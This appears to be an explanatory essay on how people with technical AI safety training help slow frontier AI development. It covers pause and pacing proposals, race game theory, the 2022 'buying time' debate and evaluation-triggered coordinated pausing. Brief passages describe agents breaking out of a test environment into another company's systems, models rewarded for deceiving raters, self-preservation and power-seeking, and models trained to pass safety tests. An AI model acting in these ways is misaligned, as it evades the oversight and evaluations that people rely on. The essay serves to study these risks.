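# How people with technical AI safety training contribute to slowing frontier AI development

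## What slowing frontier AI means and where technical knowledge enters

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build many of them, competing with one another and with developers in China. Technical research on making these models safe covers alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims people intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and the study of dangerous behaviour such as deception. Since 2022, some people with this training have turned to getting companies and governments to slow frontier AI development together.

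Much of the present concern is about automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that the company was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this was speeding up its work. If each generation of models helps to build the next, capabilities could advance faster than people can study them.

### Slowing, pacing, pausing and banning

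"Slowing" is the loosest term in use. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) uses it to cover three things: slower progress in general, for example when funding falls; shifting effort from riskier work to other work; and halting some categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe.

Pacing is deliberate control over how fast frontier capabilities advance, which may mean slowing without stopping. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines it more tightly as moderating when AIs above a stated capability level come into existence within a given jurisdiction. A pause is a temporary stop to specified frontier development. A permanent ban has no planned end, and few people propose one. Broad limits give up AI's benefits while avoiding its dangers, so most proposals for an international agreement include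 a way to lift them, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). The limits could still last a long time. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) and thought even a five-year pause might be too short.

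People who agree about the danger still disagree about which of these they want. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reported that when a group of them debated a pause in 2023, they could not agree on what the word meant. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a stop or a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Eli Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, replied a day later in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that AI companies should pause their research and development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown.

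Slowing development also differs from delaying a release. A company that withholds a finished model from customers can still train its successor, and can use the unreleased model to help. If AI research is automated, the frontier could keep advancing at nearly full speed despite a long delay before release. A rule could also stop the training of new frontier models while letting sales continue. The simplest one that the AI Futures Project proposes would do this by making companies use all their compute (the computing power for training, testing and running AI models) to run existing models for outside customers.

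### The case for slowing

The main argument for slowing frontier AI is that safety work takes time, and if developers lack the time at each stage to make the next stage safe, they will sooner or later build something they cannot control. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, makes this case in an essay on what he calls capability restraint. He expects AI systems to eventually do much of the safety research, which would speed it up a great deal, but the amount of time available would still matter.

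Whether extra time helps depends on what people can do with it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying them would have revealed little about alignment risks. He considers the models of 2026 a rich source of evidence about what goes wrong. In his judgement, an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown.

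Institutions also need time. Legislatures have to pass laws, and regulators have to hire people who understand the technology. In a June 2026 passage that Scientific American quoted, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development so that "societal structures and alignment research" can keep up.

All of this assumes that the danger is real, which some people reject. In its reply to Anthropic, *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), the Internet Governance Project, an academic group that studies internet policy, cites its own research disputing that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. Someone who accepts that view no longer has the central reason for slowing AI development, but may still have others, such as the misuse of AI in cyberattacks.

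### The case against

Slowing AI development delays the benefits of safe AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years; if he is right, many people would die because of a year's delay. Carlsmith weighs the deaths from delay against the risk of an AI catastrophe. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. He assumes, very generously, that a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would prevent all of these deaths. Even then, a year's delay is worthwhile for people now alive if it reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The threshold is lower for civilisation as a whole, because he estimates the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe at 0.1%. Carlsmith thinks the early years of a slowdown would easily meet the threshold, but he is less sure that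 a slowdown lasting decades would.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2026 analysis Carlsmith discusses, is less willing to accept delay. Counting only the interests of people alive today, he finds that a slowdown of more than a few years is generally not worth it, even if the initial risk is very high. Both calculations depend on how fast the risk falls during the delay, so a slowdown without progress on safety is hard to defend on either.

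Anthropic has warned that a company slowing alone could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers kept going, according to The Irish Times (2026). A large lead in compute does not protect a paused leader for long. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute catches up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress might slow during a pause, which would lengthen these times, while automated AI research could shorten them. However, the AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal them.

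The worry about concentrated power is the one I would expect to outlast the others, because success makes it worse.

Carlsmith sees little problem with ordinary domestic regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft without building any. Hostile countries, however, have no neutral referee, and an effective slowdown might end in a single joint project or in one country using military supremacy to hold the rest back. He adds that unrestrained development can also concentrate power. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, raised the question of who decides. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for pacing.

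### Why companies do not simply slow down

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says that each company can slow its own pace but not the pace of the others. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all acted one way, but each has a reason to act otherwise. An invented example with two companies, A and B, shows the structure. The numbers represent how good each outcome is for each company overall, with A's number first.

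| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, when both could have had 3 by slowing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose the companies agree to slow, and a company that races while the other slows faces a penalty of 2 if an inspector catches it, which happens with probability *p*. Racing while the other company slows then has an expected payoff of 4 − 2*p*, compared with 3 for slowing. Slowing is the best response to slowing when 3 ≥ 4 − 2*p*, or *p* ≥ 0.5, so the inspector has to catch at least half of all breaches.

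Mutual racing remains stable even with perfect detection, because neither company gains by being the only one to stop. If B races, A still gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing, since the penalty applies only when one company races while the other slows. A's choice therefore depends on the probability that B will slow, *q*. Slowing brings A 3*q* on average, and racing brings (4 − 2*p*)*q* + (1 − *q*), so slowing is at least as good when *p* × *q* ≥ 0.5. With perfect detection, A needs to be at least 50% confident that B will slow. If the inspector catches 80% of breaches, A needs 62.5% confidence, and at 50%, A needs certainty. Better checking reduces the trust that a deal requires, but with this penalty no amount of checking makes slowing worthwhile for a company that expects its rival to race. A penalty of 4 would halve the threshold to *p* × *q* ≥ 0.25.

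The real incentives may favor slowing more than those in the table, because the winner of a race to build uncontrollable AI loses too. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You have reason to rush if the rival is rushing. But if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which may well outweigh the benefit of a stronger position if humanity survives. In that case, each country does best by slowing if the other slows, even without a penalty for rushing. Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them take part. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a moratorium similarly serves a state's own interest once the harm from losing control is large enough relative to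 the other stakes.

But players act on the payoffs they believe they face. Carlsmith grants that a government or company that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush regardless, and will not even want a deal.

### What coordination needs, and who supplies it

A workable slowdown needs five things, and people with technical training contribute to each.

- Evidence of risk, which changes the payoffs that decision-makers believe in: evaluators test what models can do or tend to do.
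- Shared expectations that others will slow too: public advocates build them among voters and politicians, and company employees build them across rival firms.
- Precise terms, so that all sides can tell a breach from compliance: designers of slowdown rules write them.
- Verification, meaning checks that the parties are keeping the agreement: verification researchers develop the methods.
- Enforcement, which makes a breach costly: policy advisers help governments to create the powers and penalties.

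The technical part of this work is called technical governance. It makes rules for AI possible to write, check or enforce. An early example is *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), which proposes a pause when a model fails an evaluation, a test for dangerous capabilities. This is an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated precaution if a stated capability or risk appears. Before anyone can sensibly sign such a commitment, someone has to know what the test can and cannot detect.

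Drafting laws also raises technical problems. A law might require companies to devote a quarter of their compute to safety research, but the AI Futures Project expects regulators to have great difficulty telling safety research from work that makes models more capable, since most projects mix the two. It suggests requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code, so that a company that passed off capabilities work as safety research would be sharing its advances with competitors.

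Shared expectations depend more on who is speaking than on expertise. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) letter in July 2026. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate, which in the example means he was trying to raise *q*.

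### Tractability and legibility

Someone choosing between this work and technical safety research will want to know how tractable each is, meaning how much progress an added person or dollar can be expected to make. Carlsmith gives a reason to rate slowing AI low on tractability. It is an especially political problem that depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions, so large amounts of AI labour would probably help it less than they would help alignment research. Grace argues that safety researchers apply a double standard when they put enormous effort into overcoming the enormous difficulties of alignment but treat the difficulties of coordination as a reason not to try.

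In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand it. One example is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. People can see what went wrong there without training in machine learning. Wei Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists problems that are harder to understand, including the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research. Wei Dai assumes that leaders are unlikely to deploy a model while a problem they understand remains unsolved. A commenter on the first post doubted this, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler".

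A legible contribution is work whose quality and effect outsiders can easily see, check and credit. One example is a new way of detecting deception in models, published with code that others can run. An adviser who persuades an official to change a sentence in a draft bill may have done more good, but few people will hear of it, and even the adviser may not know whether the sentence would have changed anyway.

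## From 2022: whether safety researchers should work on slowing AI

In 2022, programmers and mathematicians who worried about AI were usually advised to work on alignment. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez had been giving this advice to nearly every technical person they met. That November they publicly changed their minds, arguing in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022) that about half of alignment researchers should work on delaying dangerous AI instead of trying to solve alignment directly. They thought about a fifth were already doing so.

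### The case for buying time

The three expected someone to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do) within 5 to 15 years, and they expected existing alignment methods to fail. Their central argument was that a person who delays AGI by a year contributes more than a person who does alignment research, because the delay gives the whole field another year to work.

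Emrik, a commenter on the copy that Akash Wasil posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, expressed this as an inequality. Suppose *p* people do alignment research at the same rate and AGI is *n* months away. One of them could contribute *n* months of research, or could instead delay AGI by *m* months and give the field *m* × *p* more months of research. Delaying is better when *m* × *p* > *n*. With 300 researchers and ten years to go, spending the decade on delaying AGI is better than spending it on research if the delay is more than 12 days. Emrik at first called the multiplier argument probably the most important thing they had read on the forum, but later added that they had become much less optimistic about buying time.

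The inequality treats all researchers as equal. Larsen and colleagues thought the best were plausibly worth more than 50 to 100 median ones. This strengthens the argument for everyone else to work on slowing AI, since a median researcher who delays it by a year gives the best researchers that year too. They therefore advised people with a promising approach to alignment to stay with it, and people who had tried for years without finding one to consider moving to work on slowing AI. They admitted that it is extremely hard to tell which of the top tenth of junior researchers will turn out to be exceptional.

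They also roughly estimated that each hour a researcher spent on delay gained 1.5 to 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality. They called the estimate's assumptions conservative and were already revising it. At the low end, a modest risk of doing harm would cancel the advantage.

The three expected the delay to come mainly from inside the companies. They thought leaders and staff who took the danger seriously and had concrete precautions available would do less capabilities research (work that makes models more powerful), publish less of it and trust each other enough not to race. As an example of how publication spreads advances, they cited PaLM, a Google language model. Its developers reported a 15% speed-up from running layers of the network in parallel, and anyone could use the technique once Google had published it.

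They said they knew little about government, and a commenter called Mau thought they were overlooking it. Antitrust law, for instance, might forbid some of the agreements they hoped companies would make with each other, and only a government could change that law.

### What they wanted technical people to do

The follow-up post, *Ways to buy time* (2022), marks each proposed activity as technical, non-technical or both. It counts demonstrations of failure as technical. Many AI developers had heard the theoretical arguments and wanted to see the problem in a real model. Researchers had already produced some examples, such as an agent that seemed to have learned one goal in training but turned out to have learned another when it was put in new surroundings. Larsen and colleagues wanted someone to find out whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using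 people's ratings of its answers, gives the model more reward for deceiving those people. They also wanted people to look for self-preservation and power-seeking in models that write out their reasoning. They thought this work could occupy five or more teams.

In the most ambitious project of this kind, Beth Barnes's team at the Alignment Research Center was developing evaluations that a company could run before releasing a model. The team hoped that an alarming result would make the company delay the release. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* classifies this work as governance because it provides more time but does not try to solve alignment.

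Criticizing alignment proposals also requires technical people, because many developers already knew about the alignment problem and expected the current plans to deal with it. To persuade them otherwise, a critic had to find the flaw in a plan they intended to use and explain it in their own terms. One commenter complained that critics had focused on academic proposals and that nobody had written a serious critique of the plan OpenAI's alignment researchers were pursuing.

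Talks and private conversations with company researchers needed people with different skills. Someone without technical training could book the room and arrange the series, but the person talking had to know both the alignment arguments and machine learning. One or two very good teams would be enough to run the larger events.

### Grace's case for considering a slowdown

In December 2022, Grace asked why people who feared AI had given so little thought to slowing it. She listed valuable technologies that people have held back, in response to the common answer that this can't be done. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Human cloning might make a country more competitive, yet countries have barely pursued it, even though, as far as she knows, they never explicitly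 agreed to avoid it. The researchers who first recombined DNA organised a moratorium on their own work, followed by guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.

The DNA moratorium is the closest of these to the proposals for AI, because the people who understood the experiments called the halt themselves. However, few of the technologies on the list offered their developers rewards as large as those AI companies expect. The list is therefore good evidence that restraint sometimes happens, but weaker evidence that it would hold for AI.

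Some safety researchers also feared that campaigning for a slowdown would turn their friends at AI companies against them. Grace pointed out that the median machine learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%, so many of them might welcome caution. She added that if campaigning by safety researchers really would look like a betrayal, other people could do it.

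Grace also built a simple model of a race to test the intuition that the more careful side should hurry. In it, you and an opponent each divide your effort between safety and capabilities. One version assumes that the opponent puts everything into capabilities, and that unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Switching entirely to safety cuts your chance of finishing first from 50% to zero, but half of your safety work also benefits the opponent. Your best choice is still to put everything into safety, because making the opponent's AI half safe is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe AI of your own. Grace described her models as probably not very good, and other plausible numbers favour speed, but her point was that people were assuming the answer without calculating it.

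One of her arguments is a reason to doubt that slowing AI requires technical people. Regulators who understand very little about a field routinely slow it down, usually by accident, because obstructing something is easier than making it work. If the aim is only to slow AI in general, public dislike and clumsy rules may be enough. Technical knowledge becomes necessary when people want to spare safety research and harmless uses, or to know when a restriction can safely end.

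Grace said she was unsure whether any near-term attempt to slow AI was a good idea, but tentatively guessed that some were.

### Harm from doing it badly

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the debate took place, thought buying time was one of the best uses of his own time. But he expected the world to become a lot worse if many people followed the post's advice. In his experience, telling people how powerful and dangerous AGI would be mostly made them want to help build it. He also thought outreach to machine learning researchers had led people to fit alignment arguments into the format of machine learning papers, which confused readers. Some concluded that OpenAI had aligned its language models, or that more RLHF would take care of human values.

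He also worried about the safety community itself. People whose work is persuasion have reasons to exaggerate, and he thought newcomers especially should not start with that work. Someone replied by asking why people should not give up a little integrity to win political power when the world was at stake. Habryka answered that people would still have to solve alignment afterwards, and that clear thinking was the last thing they should give up on a problem where even clever people fool themselves. He added that a group directing billions of dollars would attract people trying to redirect the money, and would be less able to resist them once its members could no longer trust each other's reasoning.

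Others defended the proposal by pointing out that little of it involved persuasion. Producing a demonstration or finding a flaw in an alignment plan is research, and Larsen and colleagues thought such work required little beyond technical skill. In their second post, they accepted many of Habryka's concerns and told readers to understand them deeply before starting. This addresses the worry about carelessness better than the worry about papers, because they wanted more papers.

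Alignment research and outreach can both fail, and it matters whether failure does harm. Max Clarke, another commenter, argued that failed alignment research leaves the world as it was, but failed outreach may make machine learning researchers unwilling to cooperate later. RobertM disagreed about the research. He wrote that many capabilities advances had come out of work that began as alignment, and gave OpenAI as the leading example.

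Jan Kulveit was harsher. He thought the post reinvented AI governance without drawing on what people in that field already knew, and that anyone it persuaded to switch was probably a poor choice for the job. He wanted people who understood both the technical and the strategic problem, and feared an influx of people who understood neither. Habryka did not think newcomers had to master the existing governance papers, many of which he regarded as political advocacy presented as inquiry. Mau suggested a minimum of about ten hours of reading and ten of conversation, on topics such as the chip supply chain and how governments and AI companies work.

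### Inside or outside the companies

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, expected about half of the proposals in *Ways to buy time* to do harm if carried out at the intended scale. He liked the other half, but thought the way to pursue them was to join a safety or governance team at an AI company, because outsiders who draft safety standards don't know which standards are feasible, and confidentiality rules keep them out of the conversations where they would learn.

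Shah's pessimism about outreach came partly from an experiment. He had asked at least 19 people to argue for working on AI alignment, and he considered all but two of their arguments clearly flawed. Often, people could not give a good reason why a larger version of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that mostly did what users asked when it could, would stop doing so. Shah guessed that about 50 people in the world could make a sound case. He thought that sending out hundreds would spread bad arguments, which lead to false beliefs and useless solutions. He had a similar objection to demonstrations, because the one that spread furthest would probably not be the most accurate.

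One researcher replied that people can do good alignment work without being able to defend the whole case for it, and that they could probably learn to defend it in one to three months. Shah agreed that they could but doubted that most would try. Another said that some people teach and write much better than they do research, and that a general feeling that the risk is real has value even if the reasons are vague. Shah thought such a feeling could also lead people to the wrong remedy. For example, they might agree to keep AI away from nuclear weapons and then stop worrying about general-purpose models. By the end of the exchange, he had narrowed his claim to say that some people could do this work well, but that it could not usefully absorb hundreds.

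The public argument went partly as he feared. A commenter returning to the thread in January 2024 credited him with the prediction and reported that many educated left-leaning people online had come to see talk of extinction as hype that served the companies. This is one person's impression, and it doesn't show whether better advocates would have done better.

Another critic, an alignment researcher, questioned the focus on companies altogether. He argued that company researchers rarely control how anyone uses the technology, and that when one company withheld a model, another soon released an equally good one. He recommended talking to the people who manage companies, use AI systems or write the laws.

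Shah's advice appeals to people with technical training regardless of its merits, because working on a safety team is a familiar job that lets them keep doing research. The advice also had a visible limit at the time, since a safety team can improve its own company's decisions but has no authority over a competitor's.

### Time gained early and time gained late

Larsen and colleagues valued a year of delay much more if it came just before AGI, because more researchers would be working by then, and they would know more about the problem and the kind of model they had to make safe. AI assistants might also make a year of alignment research at that point 5 to 10 times as valuable as a year in 2022. An evaluation that stopped a company about to release a dangerous model would cause this kind of late delay. Discouraging publication in 2022 would give researchers extra time earlier, when they didn't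 yet have those assistants or know the final design.

Slowing now can also conflict with slowing later. A careful company that uses up its lead today can't use it later. Suppose that pausing for a year now shortens the pause it could take at the end by half a year. If research time at the end is twice as valuable as research time now, the company breaks even. If it is five times as valuable, the company gives up the equivalent of two and a half years of research now to gain one.

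Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 made little sense rests on the same reasoning. But early time still has some value. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* observes that longer timelines let people build resources and improve their understanding before the critical period. Grace added that politics and public opinion can shift within a year, so one year of delay might win support for several more. Carlsmith notes a reason to pause earlier, if at all: as AI spreads the ability to make biological weapons, the world during a pause may become more dangerous.

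The conflict mostly disappears for work that prepares for a later slowdown, because writing a standard or developing a test in 2022 did not require anyone to stop that year.

### How much would one person have to achieve?

A commenter called Linch found the argument for buying time intuitively convincing, but estimated that, on a naive view, buying time was 100 times less efficient than alignment research. The estimate compared perhaps 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 30,000 people advancing AI capabilities.

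The figure follows if slowing AI means offsetting the labour of the people who build it. If all 30,000 contribute equally to progress, and a safety researcher spends a year persuading *k* of them to stop work for that year, progress falls by *k*/30,000, which delays AGI by *k*/30,000 of a year. The 300 alignment researchers each gain that much time, which together makes *k*/100 researcher-years. The persuader gave up one researcher-year, so *k* has to be 100 to break even.

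Few proposals for slowing AI depend on persuading researchers one at a time. When a company's leaders cancel a training run, or a law limits the compute that anyone may use, thousands of people slow down at once. Compute also drives progress, so the number of researchers is a poor measure of what has to stop. Max Clarke suggested that only about 30 people were really advancing alignment and only about 3,000 were really advancing capabilities. That is still 100 capabilities researchers for each alignment researcher, but the other 270 alignment people would then have only about 11 frontier researchers each to influence.

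Emrik argued that the number of capabilities workers cancels out when comparing alignment research with slowing AI, since it also sets the deadline for alignment research. Linch replied that the two meet different resistance. If alignment were available as a free software package, every major company would happily install it. Asking people to hold off building AGI goes against their interests, and becomes harder as more livelihoods depend on it. Emrik called these fair points. They are a reason to expect a low chance of success, but they don't establish a fixed hundredfold handicap.

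Including the chance of success makes the comparison clearer. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 safety researchers, one person spends a year trying to bring about a 12-month slowdown instead of doing research. The slowdown would give the field 12,000 more researcher-months. If this person's work raises the chance of it by 0.1 percentage points, the expected gain is 12 researcher-months, exactly the research time they gave up. Different assumptions would change this result a great deal.

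| Assumption | Rise in probability needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1,000 equally productive researchers | 0.1 percentage points |
| 300 equally productive researchers | 0.33 |
| 1,000, half of whom cannot work usefully during the slowdown | 0.2 |
| 1,000, and research during the slowdown is worth five times as much | 0.02 |
| 1,000, of whom ten are 50 times as productive, and the person is not one of the ten | 0.07 |
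| The same, but the person is one of the ten | 3.4 |

The last two rows show why Larsen and colleagues wanted typical researchers to move and exceptional ones to stay. With these numbers, the exceptional researcher has to achieve 50 times as much to justify switching.

Every row leaves out the possibility of harm. The same year's work might also make a slowdown less likely, for example by discrediting the cause, and that expected loss should be subtracted from the total. The calculation also treats a thousand people working for one more month as equal to one person working for a thousand months. Some research has to happen in sequence because each experiment depends on the result of the last, and extra people cannot replace the calendar time. For that research, a slowdown is worth more than the table implies.

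The weakest part is the probability, because nobody can observe a change of 0.1 percentage points. At that rate, 50 people working for a year would together have to raise the chance of a 12-month slowdown by five points, say from 10% to 15%. That is a large effect for 50 people to have on governments and some of the world's richest companies, but not an absurd one when few others are trying. The headcounts are also uncertain. Linch's 300 was only the last figure he had heard, and it dates from 2022, when the field was growing every year.

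### When solving a problem hastens deployment

All of these comparisons assume that alignment research does no harm. Wei Dai questioned this assumption in November 2025 in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Dai had felt bad, without knowing why, about the news that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, and thought the possibility of harm might be the reason.

Dai assumes that leaders will delay a model's release only over legible problems, meaning those they understand. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Suppose a company will release its model once it has solved a legible problem, which will take four years, while an illegible problem would take six. The illegible problem then remains unsolved for two years after the release. If more researchers join the work on the legible problem and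 finish it in three years, that gap grows to three years. If they had instead made the company understand the illegible problem, it would have waited six years, until both were solved. Dai concluded that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, and that work on very legible problems may do as much harm as capabilities research.

Several readers doubted that leaders would wait. One expected competition to push a company into releasing a system even after someone had clearly demonstrated a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the company in the invented example will release its model after three years whatever happens, extra work on the legible problem is clearly good, because the model comes out with one problem solved instead of none. Dai replied that the argument still applies to whichever problems do hold up a release. That is correct, but the argument then covers much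 less of safety research if leaders tolerate a lot of risk.

Others objected to treating legibility as all or nothing. When leaders half understand a problem, working on it may be the best way to help them understand the rest. Some problems may also become obvious without anyone's help as models grow more capable, and it would then be useful to have solutions ready. Dai had anticipated a related argument from Paul Christiano, one of the pioneers of RLHF, that aligning present models may teach researchers what they need for the harder and less legible task of aligning much more capable ones. Dai questioned how much the first task helps with the second, and asked whether there were even less legible problems that would be safer to work on.

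Another commenter thought Dai had the mechanism slightly wrong. He worried less about false confidence than about solutions to legible problems making the illegible ones worse, and RLHF was his main example.

The argument is awkward for people working on a slowdown, because if a pause ends when developers have solved a list of problems, the list will include only legible ones. Dai made a similar criticism of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had by then turned to public outreach. In Dai's view, MIRI was concentrating on a single danger, misaligned AI taking over. If someone announced a breakthrough in alignment, the public would see no reason to keep waiting, although other serious problems would still be open. Dai preferred to stop AI development first, then look patiently for the considerations that everyone had missed.

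### Carlsmith on doing both

By March 2026, some advocates of restraint wanted the safety community to largely abandon technical research and promote a slowdown instead, a bigger shift than Larsen and colleagues had asked for. Carlsmith disagreed in his essay on capability restraint. He thinks serious work on making AI safe is worth doing even if alignment turns out to be hard. He also supports putting significant effort into slowing AI, and he does not think the political difficulty is a decisive objection. People have managed enormous efforts before, such as the Allies' mobilisation of 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War.

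His main reason is that a slowdown will probably be short. He thinks a large coalition of countries could use controls on compute to stop anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years. Keeping those controls effective for decades would be far harder, because governments change and withdraw from agreements, and research on better algorithms is difficult to detect when it doesn't require a conspicuous facility. He therefore thinks people have to use the time to learn how to make real systems safe, and especially how to make AI systems that can do alignment research themselves.

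Carlsmith also objects to plans that only call for a halt. He prefers a regime that requires developers to meet a safety standard at each new level of capability and lets them continue once they have. Setting that standard and judging whether developers have met it requires the knowledge that technical safety research produces. He expects governments to be less willing to adopt a plan that has no way to approve further development. He grants that anything more complicated than a complete halt might be unworkable at first, and that a halt could still be worthwhile.

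The break-even calculation partly supports him, because extra time is worth less as more researchers switch to campaigning. If 900 of the 1,000 researchers leave to campaign, a 12-month slowdown gives the remaining 100 only 1,200 researcher-months. To break even, each campaigner would then have to raise the probability of a slowdown by 1 percentage point instead of 0.1.

Someone who favours the near-complete pivot can answer that those researcher-months were worth little. If alignment research on anything like present systems is hopeless, or mainly produces discoveries that make models more capable, researchers could use the time for something else. One option Carlsmith discusses is to develop ways of enhancing human abilities and leave the problem to more capable people. He points out that even they might eventually have to study real AI systems, and would then face the same difficulty of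 doing so safely.

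## From 2023: evaluators and agreements to pause at a danger sign

Under the regime Carlsmith prefers, developers continue once they have met a safety standard, so someone has to be able to test whether a model meets it. By 2023, Barnes's team was doing this kind of testing under the name ARC Evals. It is now an independent non-profit called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). OpenAI gave the team early access to GPT-4, and Anthropic gave it access to two versions of Claude. According to Alaga and Schuett, the team concluded that the versions it tested did not have dangerous capabilities, so nobody had to decide what to do about a bad result.

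### How a test can trigger a slowdown

*Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk Chris Painter (2025) gave as METR's policy director, uses the example of biological weapons. The evaluator chooses a dangerous capability, here the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon, and builds a test for it. The next step is to set a threshold, a result that counts as a danger sign, and the last is to attach a response to it. In Painter's example, the company has to make sure the model refuses such requests and that nobody can steal its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and train the refusals away. If the company isn't ready to do this, it stops advancing its models' capabilities until it is.

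Painter wants evaluators to give a model harder and harder tasks until it starts to fail, so that they can establish an upper limit on what it can do. He warns that companies can easily slip into reporting how a model did on some tests without establishing any limit.

The threshold also has to be below the dangerous level, because models improve between tests. Suppose a company tests every three months and the capability doubles every four months. The capability can grow by a factor of about 1.7 between tests, so the threshold can be at most about 60% of the dangerous level. If progress becomes twice as fast, the factor rises to 2.8 and the threshold has to drop to 35%.

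### The coordinated pausing scheme

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) worked out how one failed test could lead several companies to pause development. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought companies should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

In their scheme, if a model fails, its developer stops training it and postpones any scheduled runs. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to similar ones that customers already use, and stops publishing related research. The other developers then hear about the failure and do the same with their own similar models. Nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are public, so participants would have to keep the weights of frontier models private.

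During the pause, the developer isolates the model, guards it against theft and tries to find out why it failed. It then tries to make the model safer through further training, and adds controls such as limits on who may use it. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting this threshold higher than the danger threshold, with harder and more varied tests.

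They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has authority over the pause.

| Version | Who runs the tests | What makes developers pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | A contract with penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | An agreement with the auditor, who checks compliance | The auditor |
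| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A law, with fines | A regulator, advised by the auditor |

Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require pausing, but they consider the mutual auditor especially promising because it combines consistent tests with a realistic chance of adoption. In 2023, they thought ARC Evals was the only organisation able to fill that role. If only a contract binds a company, it can pay the penalty and carry on. The penalty therefore has to outweigh the gain from racing, as in the example of companies A and B, and Alaga and Schuett suggest tying it to revenue.

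They leave two technical questions open: where the danger threshold should be, and what makes two models similar. If similarity is defined narrowly, a rival whose model has the same dangerous capability could keep training because its architecture is different. If it is defined broadly, a single failed test could stop the whole industry, which would give a company that had fallen behind a reason to want a failure.

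Developers could also train models to pass the tests, though keeping the test data private would make this harder. A company may release a different model from the one an auditor tested, as happened with GPT-4. And if researchers keep improving algorithms with small models during the pause, capabilities could jump when large training runs resume.

### Antitrust law

An agreement among competitors to stop developing a product may be illegal. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Alaga and Schuett warn that US courts might not accept the public benefit of a pause as a defence.

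They suggest several ways to reduce the antitrust risk. Each company could commit to pausing without discussing it with the others, or a shared auditor could report a failed test so that competitors need not speak to each other. An agreement should not restrict prices or output in ways that let the companies profit, and the companies should not retaliate against a developer that stays out. Legislators could also grant a limited exemption, as they have in other industries. They are not antitrust specialists and recommend getting a legal opinion.

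Companies that make separate commitments avoid an explicit agreement, but they lose some of the reassurance that makes coordination worthwhile. A company that cannot ask a rival about its plans has to rely on what the rival publishes.

### If-then commitments in company policies

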